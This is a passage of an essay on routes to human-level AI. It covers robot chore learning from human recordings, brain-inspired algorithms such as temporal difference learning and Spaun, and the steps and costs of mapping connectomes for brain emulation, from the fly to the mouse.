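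Recording people without a robot is cheaper. Sunday, an American start-up, has people do chores in gloves with the same shape and sensor layout as its robot's hands. The gloves cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). They partly address Brooks's complaint about training on video, because sensors at the fingertips can collect data that video lacks.

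For *Project Go-Big*, Figure made an agreement with Brookfield, a property firm that owns over 100,000 homes, for help gathering video filmed from people's own point of view. Figure's robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from such video alone. This is an easier test of learning from video than washing up, because a robot walking round a sofa doesn't have to judge how hard to squeeze anything. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that by September 2026 Figure planned to spend a billion dollars within a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

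Robots can practise in simulation when real-world practice would be slow or dangerous. Figure trained its balance network in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying their physical properties so that the network would not depend on one exact weight or level of floor friction. The trained network worked on real robots. Robots can also practise on real objects. After training on the glove recordings, Sunday's model learns from the mistakes of a fleet of robots in the company's building.

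### Mental work in late 2026

AI has advanced furthest in work that needs no body. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He would do it only for enjoyment or to explain something. He added that he still unloads the dishwasher himself (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*).

Software has changed just as quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that AI could often complete very large software projects that needed few new ideas and had results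 that were easy to check.

Slower checking also helps to explain why robots are behind. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof automatically, often in seconds, and use the result for training. A robot has to fold a shirt before a person or another program can check the fold. In the laundry test described below, the 778 successful folds alone took about 30 hours of robot time.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

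*ACT-2 Preview* (2026), published in July by the company Sunday, reports that the company's wheeled robot Memo folded and stacked clothes successfully in 99.1 percent of 785 attempts, in homes where it had never been. Knowable Magazine had once advised against asking a robot to fold laundry, in the headline of its article *Need laundry folded?* In Sunday's tests, the clothes started in baskets, in piles or on the floor. Sunday used the same model throughout and collected no training data in the homes. Two people checked each result, and 98.3 percent of the successful folds scored at least four stars out of five.

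The test covered nine types of garment but excluded socks, bras and underwear. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, much longer than most people take. A pile of 30 garments would take it over an hour, and at this success rate about one pile in four would include at least one failure. Memo was also learning to vacuum, tidy toys and fasten zips, but Sunday had not yet shown that Memo could do any of these as reliably.

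Figure tested a wider range of work and got a lower score. Its Helix 2.5 model, announced on 17 September, controlled humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the chores: putting scattered toys and other objects in a basket, folding towels and putting them away, and making beds. The robots had practised each chore elsewhere. They finished the whole chore in 56 percent of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

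Both companies also measured how much broad training contributed. When Figure trained a second model on the same examples of the chores but without its large collection of human behaviour, success fell to 9 percent. Sunday's model without broad training folded clothes successfully 96 percent of the time in familiar settings but only 14 percent in unfamiliar ones, apparently because training only on the chore had tied its skill to the settings it practised in. An eighth of the broad training data raised success in unfamiliar settings to 90 percent, and all of it raised success to 100 percent, with 50 attempts for each result.

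The way researchers score a test can make similar robots look different. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a model called VLAct scored 82.5 percent on long tasks in which new objects replaced the familiar ones, compared with 47.5 percent for a model without VLAct's extra training. Each task had ten trials, and the robot earned partial credit for each completed step. A robot that succeeds at each of three independent steps 82.5 percent of the time finishes all three only 56 percent of the time.

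Success also varies widely from model to model. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models, all trained on the same demonstrations, on seven tasks with four types of robot. The LM-X model succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7 percent, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, by then over a year old, in 36.4 percent. Each model had 20 trials per task, so the overall gap is convincing, but the result for any one task could easily be off by 10 percentage points. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 57.4 percent on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks. This was 10.8 points above the previous best, and the gain was largest for combinations of tasks that the model had not been trained on.

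Speed has improved less evenly than success rates. In April 2026, Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reported on a model from Generalist that did a range of dexterous jobs at what the company considered production-level success rates. The same month, Positronic Robotics' *Nebius Build Berlin* gave results for four freely available models that moved items from one bin to another. The best worked at 5 percent of human speed and needed human help about every four minutes.

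A human-level robot would have to start an unfamiliar job with about as little help as a new employee. Sunday came close to this for folding clothes. It gave each of four copies of its model a single demonstration of a different way to fold, and each copy could then fold a new garment that way. For most jobs, robots still need much more preparation. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence offered companies its latest models, but customers still upload data from their own robots and train the model further for the task. Buyers of 1X's household robot NEO can book a remote expert to supervise chores the robot does not know.

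### Hanson on language models

Hanson still thought human-level AI was far off when he wrote *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, while the language model GPT-3 was making news. He put his median date at about 2150 and offered to bet that it would not arrive within 30 years. He recalled that impressive demonstrations had persuaded him in 1983 that human-level AI was near, so he had left his physics degree for Silicon Valley. Similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He preferred to track the share of world income that went to AI, which was still very small. He thought brain emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

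The comparison with 1983 was fair when language models mainly produced demonstrations. It is much weaker now that programmers use them for much of their paid work and mathematicians get new proofs from them.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a more recent post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that AI has become very good at mathematics and coding and seems great at writing essays, but he doubts that these abilities will carry over to most other jobs. He argues that mathematics and coding are easy to check, and that simulated physics has so far brought only limited gains in physical work. He also sees little sign that AI has raised programmers' pay, as it should if it makes them more productive. Even if AI improved itself very rapidly in mathematics and coding, he would expect it to take decades to spread through the economy.

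One reader made a good objection under the post, which was that software firms had adopted AI agents too recently to have completed even one annual round of reviews and hiring plans, so the effect could not yet appear in pay. Pay also depends on how fast firms reorganise, and not just on what the software can do, which is what determines whether a human-level robot is feasible.

Hanson's doubt about transfer is more convincing. He suspects that clever people have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning, so an AI that excels at mathematics would not learn other jobs much faster. The robot results partly support him, since skill at proving theorems has not enabled models to do chores such as making a bed, and the companies that build household robots had to collect a lot of physical data. But training on recordings of many different activities then made robots far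 better at particular chores in places where they had not been trained. The main uncertainty for this path is now how many kinds of physical work one such collection can cover.

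## The second path: learning from how the brain is organised

Researchers on the second path want to know, at least in outline, how brains produce behaviour, whereas a company that trains robots on recordings of people only needs to know what people do. The researchers work out what a part of an animal's brain computes, write it as an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) in software and test it in a machine. If the machine does what the animal does, they may have found a principle engineers can use.

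The builders choose how much biology to keep. Michigan Tech's *Research into Neuromorphic Robots* describes the work of Hongyu An, who keeps the brain's ways of representing places and linking events because a robot needs them to navigate and adapt. He leaves out ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known principle that AI shares with the brain concerns learning from reward. This kind of learning is difficult when the outcome of an action is delayed. A robot that grips a wet glass badly may not drop it until several seconds and dozens of movements later, and it then has to work out which movement was the mistake.

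Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a solution, temporal difference learning, in the early 1980s. At every moment, the program predicts how much reward is still to come. If r(t) is the reward at time t and V(t) is the predicted total from then on, the program calculates an error at each step:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when events turn out better than the program predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The program corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth and the reward is 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.1 on the first trial, to 0.19 on the second and to about 0.65 after ten. Because each prediction also depends on the one after it, the learning spreads backwards over many trials from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it.

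Dopamine neurons, which lie deep in the brain and release the chemical dopamine over wide areas, follow this equation closely. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) analysed experiments in which a monkey touched a lever when a light came on and received fruit juice. The table gives the errors calculated from the equation when the juice is worth 1, γ is 1 and the light comes on unpredictably.

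| Situation | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst after the juice |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 | Fired a burst after the light and did not react to the juice |
| After training, no juice arrives | +1 | −1 | Fell below their normal rate just when the juice was due |

Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded in this way. Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning as well as accompany it. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food no longer surprises it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that rats did learn about the added cue when researchers activated their dopamine neurons.

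AI researchers had this idea before neuroscientists found it in the brain. Sutton and Barto took it from psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour, and a program had used it to learn backgammon before Schultz and colleagues published their paper. Neuroscientists could recognise the signal because they already had the equation. The case shows that evolution and engineers can arrive at the same principle, but it is weak evidence that studying neurons is a quick way to find one.

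Vision is a better example. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view, and other cells that respond to the same edge over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an image-recognition network from alternating layers of both types. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, use a similar arrangement. They slide one small filter across the whole image, so a 5-by-5 filter needs only 25 adjustable numbers to find an edge anywhere in a 224-by-224 grey image, while a unit that connects to every pixel needs 50,176. For engineers' purposes, this reuse improves on the brain, which has separate synapses for each part of the view and cannot use one set for all of them.

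### Spaun, a brain model that does things

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo went further and combined many such principles in a single model, Spaun. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) introduced the model, which had 2.5 million spiking neurons. It received 28-by-28-pixel images and answered by drawing with a simulated arm.

The same model did eight tasks without any adjustment between them. It could copy a handwritten digit, recognise one, learn which of three choices gave the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, pick up a rule from examples and complete a number pattern such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?". An image of the letter A followed by a number indicated which task to do.

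To remember the list 4, 7, 2, Spaun first compresses each image from 784 numbers, one per pixel, into a much shorter list of numbers that Eliasmith calls a semantic pointer. Similar images produce similar pointers. Spaun then converts the pointer into one that stands for the concept, such as FOUR, and ties it to a pointer for its position in the list:

memory = FOUR ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2 + TWO ⊗ P3

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution. The k-th number of a ⊗ b is the sum of a(j) × b(k − j) over every j, with the index wrapping round at the end of the list. The result is the same length as a and b, so the memory stays the same size however many digits it holds. To recall the second digit, Spaun reverses the operation for P2 and gets a noisy version of SEVEN, which it matches to the nearest stored concept. Separate software calculates the connection strengths that make groups of spiking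 neurons carry out these steps approximately.

Spaun recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits that it had not seen before, while people manage about 98 percent on a similar set. On number patterns, its score was 88 percent after an adjustment to make it comparable with people's, and people score 89 percent on the equivalent problems in a standard intelligence test. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition that accounts for human behavior* (2023), however, argues that these comparisons are too loose for such a complex model, and offers a smaller model of a single memory task instead.

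As software for a robot, Spaun was very limited. Conventional neural networks in 2012 already recognised over 99 percent of the same digits. Spaun could not move its eye or learn a completely new task, and it knew little beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its successor, described in Choo's *Spaun 2.0*, has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. It can process colour photographs and follow simple instructions, such as adding 3 to every number in a list and reporting the second result, but a human brain has about 13,000 times as many neurons. Simulation was also slow. *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* (2017) reports that a version with almost 4 million neurons took 66 seconds on a graphics processor to simulate one second.

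But Spaun does show that a little understanding of how the brain is organised can add more ability than a large increase in neurons. The Fudan University simulation had about 34,000 times as many neurons as the original Spaun, but its random local wiring gave it no comparable set of skills. In his talk *How to build a brain* (2023), Eliasmith complained that brain models often get bigger without doing anything more interesting. He regards the brain as a controller for the body, so he thinks a bigger model should be a better controller.

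### Columns, steering and neuromorphic robots

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins looks for one principle behind the whole cortex. He proposes that the cortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. A column that receives signals from a fingertip combines what the finger feels with the finger's location on the object. A curved rim could belong to a glass or a bowl, but columns for several fingers can exchange signals that narrow the candidates to the object that fits what all the fingers feel.

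The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, has built this idea into a program called Monty. In simulation, Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects by moving a sensor over them. This is a narrow test compared with making a bed in an unfamiliar home. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the columns share one algorithm.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his account, more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits that steer this learning with signals such as those for pain, hunger and social approval. If he is right, an engineer would need a learning algorithm and a set of steering signals, but not an adult's memories.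 Byrnes offers a theory but no working program, so the evidence has to come from neuroscience.

Other researchers test brain-like algorithms in machines. Gaidos (2013), in *Designing Brain-Based Robots*, reported on a robot at the Technical University of Munich that learned to adjust its position when lifting a glass according to how much water was in it. Eliasmith's group used Spaun's arm controller, running on neuromorphic hardware, to move a real robot arm. When the arm had to hold an unfamiliar weight, its aim improved greatly after a couple of reaches, and after 30 minutes of training it went straight to the target. *Exploiting semantic information in a spiking neural SLAM system* (2023) applies Spaun's methods to mapping a place while tracking one's own position in it.

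An's robots learn to navigate mazes that psychologists designed for animals. In a T-shaped maze, the robot has to learn which cue marks the correct turn. In a Barnes maze, it has to use landmarks to find which of the many holes in a round platform is the escape hole. The researchers check whether its route becomes faster and more direct with practice. Michigan Tech gives no scores, so it is hard to tell whether these robots navigate any better than robots with conventional software.

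The clearest advantage of neuromorphic chips is their low power use. Intel's Loihi chip runs up to a million neurons on milliwatts, while an ordinary computer for a humanoid uses 40 watts or more. For the robot in the earlier energy budget, eliminating the computer's 100 watts would extend working time from 4 hours to 5 when walking and from 8 hours to about 13 when standing. That gain would depend on fitting capable software onto such chips, and none of these experiments has come close to the range of chores that trained networks can do.

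### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

In November 2026, Stanford University began a much larger effort to model the human brain. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of about 140 hours each, and train an artificial neural network on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

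The project will combine two types of brain scan. Functional MRI tracks blood flow and shows where the brain is active to within about a millimetre, but it responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and times them to the millisecond, but locates them poorly. In the first of ten planned sets of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both types of scan and people's behaviour could show brain activity in finer detail than either scan alone. The team has yet to test this.

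The planned model would be a simulation and not an emulation, although The Transmitter calls it a "digital twin". Training will adjust the network until its predictions match the recordings, but very different internal wiring can produce the same recordings. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. If a thousand of them fire more and a thousand of their neighbours fire less, the scan may look the same. Like the language model trained on a diary, the network would lack any memory that never affected the recordings.

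Meta's TRIBE v2 model illustrates the difference. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of brain scans of 720 people and predicts activity at 70,000 points in the brain, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*. On one set of high-quality scans, its predictions matched the group's average response twice as well as a typical individual's scan did. This is useful for research, but an emulation has to reproduce how one person differs from the average.

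These models could still contribute to the second path. The Stanford team hopes to extract principles of how neural circuits work, and Meta hopes such principles will guide the design of AI. So far, AI has mostly helped brain modelling rather than the reverse, since TRIBE v2 relies on three existing AI models to process text, sound and video before it predicts brain activity. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity explains it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on this question and on whether an explanation also requires modelling the body.

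### Why the path looked slow

Hanson thought the knowledge needed for this path would come late. The path requires working out what the brain's parts achieve together, which copying a brain does not. For example, a team copying a brain has to model how dopamine changes a synapse, but doesn't need to know that dopamine signals a prediction error.

Moravec also thought in 1994 that imitating nervous systems was a very slow approach, partly because examining working brains was tedious, though he acknowledged that new instruments might change this. He preferred to build progressively more capable robots and look to biology now and then for hints.

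Tools for mapping the brain have improved much faster than our understanding of how it works. Davi Bock, who has spent about 20 years mapping neural wiring, said in WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026) that imaging and automated analysis had matured in the past five years or so, but that researchers were "still far away from understanding" how the brain's neurons produce thought and behaviour.

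Even the theory of dopamine, one of neuroscience's great successes, is still disputed after three decades. Dopamine release can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original equation does not predict. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward. A modified equation can explain the first of these findings, but Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

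However, engineers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to settle such questions. Temporal difference learning works in machines whatever dopamine turns out to do, and convolutional networks succeeded without a complete theory of vision. Understanding the whole brain would be slow, but the second path may be much faster if a few principles are enough.

### Whether brain-like AI would come before a copied brain

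This possibility raises an objection to Hanson's order of events. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that research intended to produce brain emulations might produce brain-inspired AI first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book, describes the two outcomes as different degrees of copying. Copying the brain very closely produces an emulation, while copying only a few key insights could produce an AI quite unlike a person.

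Byrnes makes the stronger claim that brain-like AI would almost certainly come before whole brain emulation. To copy a brain, researchers need to know how its neurons respond and how its synapses change with experience. Their first attempts will probably fail, and they will struggle to find the fault in a circuit without knowing what it is supposed to do. By the time the copy works, they should therefore understand the brain's learning algorithm. Engineers could build that algorithm into a machine and train it from scratch, without scanning a brain.

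A rough comparison of sizes supports part of this argument. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fill about 775 megabytes at two bits each. Storing the strength of every synapse in one adult brain took 430 terabytes in the earlier calculation, about 550,000 times as much. Any instructions for learning in the genome are therefore far more compact than what a person has learned. But a short algorithm may still be hard to find, and the genome relies on the chemistry of a growing embryo to turn its instructions into a brain.

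Defenders of copying can reply that much of the work requires no such insight. Microscopes can become faster and tracing software more accurate without anyone learning how the brain thinks. Asimov Press reports that a 2023 estimate put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at more than $7 billion, and that newer methods could bring it down to about $100 million. Researchers can also build a model of a cell by injecting current into a neuron, recording its voltage and adjusting the model until its responses match the neuron's. They could find faults in a larger simulated circuit by comparing its activity with recordings from a real brain, but only if they can record enough of the right neurons.

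A commenter in the reading group compared emulation to stealing technology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Better lock-picking tools yield none of the technology until the lock opens, and then all of it at once. Asimov Press likewise expects emulations to help researchers discover the brain's computational methods, which would mean copying the brain before understanding how it computes.

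The fall in scanning costs is good evidence for the defenders, but only on scanning. Nobody has made a faithful copy of a human brain by fitting cell models to a map, so the claim that researchers can correct a whole emulation without understanding it remains untested. The record of AI is mixed evidence for Byrnes. Convolutional networks show that a finding from a few cells can be useful long before anyone has a complete wiring map. But the recent advances in language, mathematics and household robots came mainly from more data, more computing and better training, with little help from new maps of the brain.

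Byrnes's side has a clear advantage in that even partial success is useful. A company can use a single good principle as soon as somebody finds it, whereas Hanson himself expects an almost-finished emulation to be nearly useless. If work on copying brains reveals how they learn, engineers will have good reason to use that knowledge before the first copy is ready.

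## Copying a specific brain: preserving, scanning and tracing it

Running a model of a particular person's brain requires that brain's connectome. The largest finished connectome, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly, which together are about the size of a poppy seed. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, explained how they made it. Cell published the final version of the paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026. Mapping a human brain would require much the same steps.

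| Step | Main choices | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Pump chemicals through the blood vessels, or soak the tissue | Swollen cells, broken membranes |
| Slicing or expanding | Thin sections, thick slabs or a swelling gel | Lost or folded sections, cracks, uneven swelling |
| Imaging | Electron or light microscope | Blurred synapses |
| Alignment | Shift whole images, or also stretch parts of them | Axons that jump sideways between images |
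| Tracing | Follow one neuron at a time, or join small fragments | Split or merged neurons |
| Finding synapses | One detector for the whole brain, or several | Missed or false connections |
| Proofreading | Check everything, or only the larger pieces | Loose fragments that belong to no neuron |

### Preserving the tissue

A brain begins to break down within minutes after its blood stops flowing. A fixative such as glutaraldehyde prevents this by linking proteins together, which kills the cells but holds their structure in place. In a large brain, the fixative has to travel through the blood vessels because it would take too long to soak through to the middle, so a blocked vessel can leave a whole region to decay.

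Electron microscopes also need a heavy-metal stain, usually osmium, to make the membranes visible. *The mind of a mouse*, a proposal to map a whole mouse brain, lists staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly as an unsolved technical problem. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. Technicians could cut it into blocks before staining, but would then have to match the blocks up again along every cut.

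The fly team dissected hundreds of five-day-old males, inspected each nervous system for damage, X-rayed 44 of them and kept the best one. Anyone copying a particular person has only one brain, so the preparation would have to succeed the first time.

### Electron microscopes and swelling gels

Tracing the thinnest branches of neurons requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) no more than a few tens of nanometres across, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so researchers have mostly used electron microscopes.

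Berg and colleagues used a heated knife to cut the fly's nervous system into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. A microscope scanned the surface of each slab, a beam of ions shaved off 8 nanometres, and the cycle repeated about 2,500 times per slab. Seven microscopes produced 160 trillion voxels in 13 months. Shaving gives very even layers, but it destroys the tissue, so nobody can repeat a bad scan. The alternative is to cut the whole brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and keep them. Technicians can then rescan a section, but sections may tear, fold or go missing. Software can often bridge one missing section, but several in a row can make it impossible to tell which thin axon continues where.

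Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger instead. Researchers soak it in a polymer that swells when they add water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Asimov Press reports that the latest versions enlarge a brain 20 times in each direction. A light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can then distinguish details that were originally about 12 nanometres apart. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain would fill about 4 litres and a human brain nearly 10 cubic metres. Researchers would have to cut a human brain into pieces first. Uneven swelling makes the distances in the image wrong, and some synapses are faint or invisible if the fluorescent labels do not reach every part of a piece.

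Even a sharp image is hard to trace when thousands of similar axons run side by side. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a solution that the non-profit E11 Bio is developing, called protein barcoding. Researchers give the neurons genes that make each one produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins. Each protein can be present or absent, so there are 262,144 (2^18) possible combinations. Fluorescent antibodies then show which proteins each fragment contains. If a tracing program loses an axon at a crack and finds two candidates on the other side, the one with the matching barcode is very probably the right one.

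The barcodes do not have to be unique. If all combinations were equally common, each would occur about 270 times among a mouse's 70 million neurons, but two neighbouring neurons would rarely share one. For copying a person, the greater difficulty is that neurons have to produce the proteins while they are alive, so the person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion with barcodes |
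|---|---|---|
| Images | Grey, showing stained membranes | More than 20 channels, showing chosen molecules |
| Finest detail | 8 nanometres in the male fly | About 12 nanometres |
| Demonstrated on | A whole fly nervous system | Part of a mouse's hippocampus |
| Cost of imaging a mouse brain | $200–300 million | About a tenth as much, by Payne's estimate |
| Preparation before death | None | Gene therapy |

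Electron microscopy has a much better record so far. But at the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the Oxford researcher David Dalrymple listed it among the methods he thought would not work for copying a brain on a ten-year schedule, and suggested expansion with fluorescent labels instead. Expansion can record molecules that electron microscopes miss and that a working model may need. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker tissue, which would mean fewer cuts, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as less mature than expansion.

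### Lining up the images and tracing the neurons

Next, a computer has to line up the images. The thinnest axons are less than 100 nanometres wide, so a misalignment of that size can join an axon in one image to its neighbour in the next.

The cuts between slabs are the hardest places. Michał Januszewski of Google, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, said that the tissue does not quite meet when the computer rejoins two slabs. A generative model fills in the narrow gap so that later programs can treat the tissue as continuous. The filling is a guess, and a wrong one would be hard to notice once the seam has disappeared. At the fly's neck, the cut surfaces of the brain and the nerve cord met at an angle of about 25 degrees because the team had cut them in different directions, and software had to bend both volumes until they fitted.

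Tracing comes next. For the fly, Google used flood-filling networks, which start from one pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). This resembles the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program, which fills an area until it reaches an outline, but the network has to recognise outlines that are faint or broken. The network makes two kinds of mistake. A split divides one neuron into two pieces, so some of its connections go missing. A merge joins two neurons into one false neuron with the connections of both.

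Google's newer system, PATHFINDER, automates more of the work of putting the pieces together. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, describe how it works:

1. It divides the images into fragments that are deliberately too small, because small fragments are less likely to contain parts of two neurons.
2. It looks for fragments that might belong together.
3. For each possible join, a neural network judges whether the combined shape looks like part of a real neuron. Engineers trained this network on real axons and on false ones that they made by joining pieces of different axons.
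4. It searches for the set of joins that produces the most plausible neurons overall.

In a test on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER left 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. Rieger and colleagues then trained its shape-judging network partly on computer-generated false axons, which reduced the rate to 0.76. They calculate that this 4.4 percent improvement would save up to 157 person-years of correction on a whole mouse brain, which implies a total of about 3,600 person-years before the improvement. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of axons and dendrites, so even a good program leaves millions of mistakes in that volume.

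### Finding synapses and correcting mistakes

At a fly synapse, the cell that sends the signal has a T-shaped structure called a T-bar, which usually faces several receiving cells. Berg and colleagues found 46 million T-bars with one neural network and 312 million receiving sites with another. They checked the results against small cubes of tissue in which people had labelled every synapse by hand. About 82 percent of the connections the networks reported were real, and the networks found about 81 percent of the real ones.

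The first version of the T-bar detector performed poorly in the lamina, a part of the fly's visual system where some T-bars have a different shape. The team noticed because it had labelled test cubes there, so it trained another detector for that region. A human brain has many more regions, and someone would have to label enough synapses by hand in each one to discover this kind of failure.

Twenty-nine people spent three years proofreading the fly reconstruction, which the team estimates from its records took about 44 person-years. They first reattached cell bodies to their main fibres, split the worst false merges and traced the large branches. They then judged whether pairs of neighbouring fragments belonged together, and tried to find the right neuron for every loose fragment with at least 100 connections.

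*Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learned from these yes-or-no answers to rank possible joins, so that people can find 90 percent of the correct ones with 20 percent of the effort. For the male fly, the program joined about 200,000 small fragments to neurons without anyone checking each one. The team accepted an error rate of about 3 percent for these because each fragment had few connections. This saved about 4 person-years of work, but people still had to put in 44.

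Proofreaders could also compare neurons of the same type, because a missing branch is easier to notice when the matching neuron on the other side of the brain has it. Flies are well suited to this. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) counts 11,710 cell types that researchers can identify from one animal to the next, or about 14 neurons per type. Neurons in the human cortex have no such individual counterparts, so proofreaders couldn't use this check there, though it is one of their best.

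An earlier map of a female fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That brain has about 140,000 neurons, so the team mapped roughly 4,200 per person-year, compared with 3,800 for the male. The teams worked to different standards, so the difference means little, but better software had not yet reduced the human labour needed per neuron to finish a map.

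### How complete the fly's map is

Published counts of the male fly's connections differ. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives 124 million, Google gives 125 million and IBTimes Australia gives more than 300 million. The highest count probably includes connections to loose fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. According to the preprint, the software detected 312 million connections, but only 40.1 percent of them, about 125 million, have a traced neuron at both ends. The preprint gives 166,691 neurons, which the published version rounds to 166,700.

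The map therefore leaves out many connections. If the detector's mistakes are spread evenly, the 125 million connections include about a third of the fly's real ones. Strong links between neurons consist of many synapses, so most strong links should still be visible when some synapses are missing. This is good enough for research on how fly circuits work, and the map has already contributed to studies of vision, taste and social behaviour. Copying an individual leaves less room for error, because the missing connections may be among those that distinguish that individual from others.

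### From a fly to a mouse

The next major target is a whole mouse brain. In 2025, researchers completed a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large. Imaging is ahead of tracing. A researcher quoted in the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* said that scientists already had images of a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere at the same resolution.

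In 2023, the British research charity Wellcome estimated that mapping a complete mouse brain with the methods of the time would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five of those years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years. Payne's summary of the same estimate adds $800 million for aligning and tracing the images, which makes proofreading 86 to 95 percent of the total cost.

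Asimov Press's much lower estimate of $100 million assumes about five years of work and relies on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. PATHFINDER probably can't cut the cost that far by itself. Wellcome's figures imply at least $70,000 per person-year, so the 3,600 person-years of correction that remain with PATHFINDER would cost about $250 million. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 years of full-time work. That is very close to the 3,600 person-years of correction, so the speed probably describes a person working with PATHFINDER rather than the program alone.

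The $100 million price therefore depends on barcodes or further automation, and nobody has yet demonstrated either on a whole mammal brain. When Payne announced E11 Bio's method in December 2024, E11 Bio planned to increase both the volume of tissue and the variety of barcodes about tenfold each year, and to finish a mouse brain within five years. Payne thought later mouse brains might cost as little as $10 million each, once the equipment existed.

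Storage is a further problem. Wellcome's mouse project would produce about 500,000 terabytes of images, and *The mind of a mouse* estimates twice as much. Keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so Payne expects computers to compress them as they arrive. Compression is risky when copying a person because the scan destroys the brain, so the builders could not recover a discarded detail if they later found they needed it.

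### From a mouse to a person

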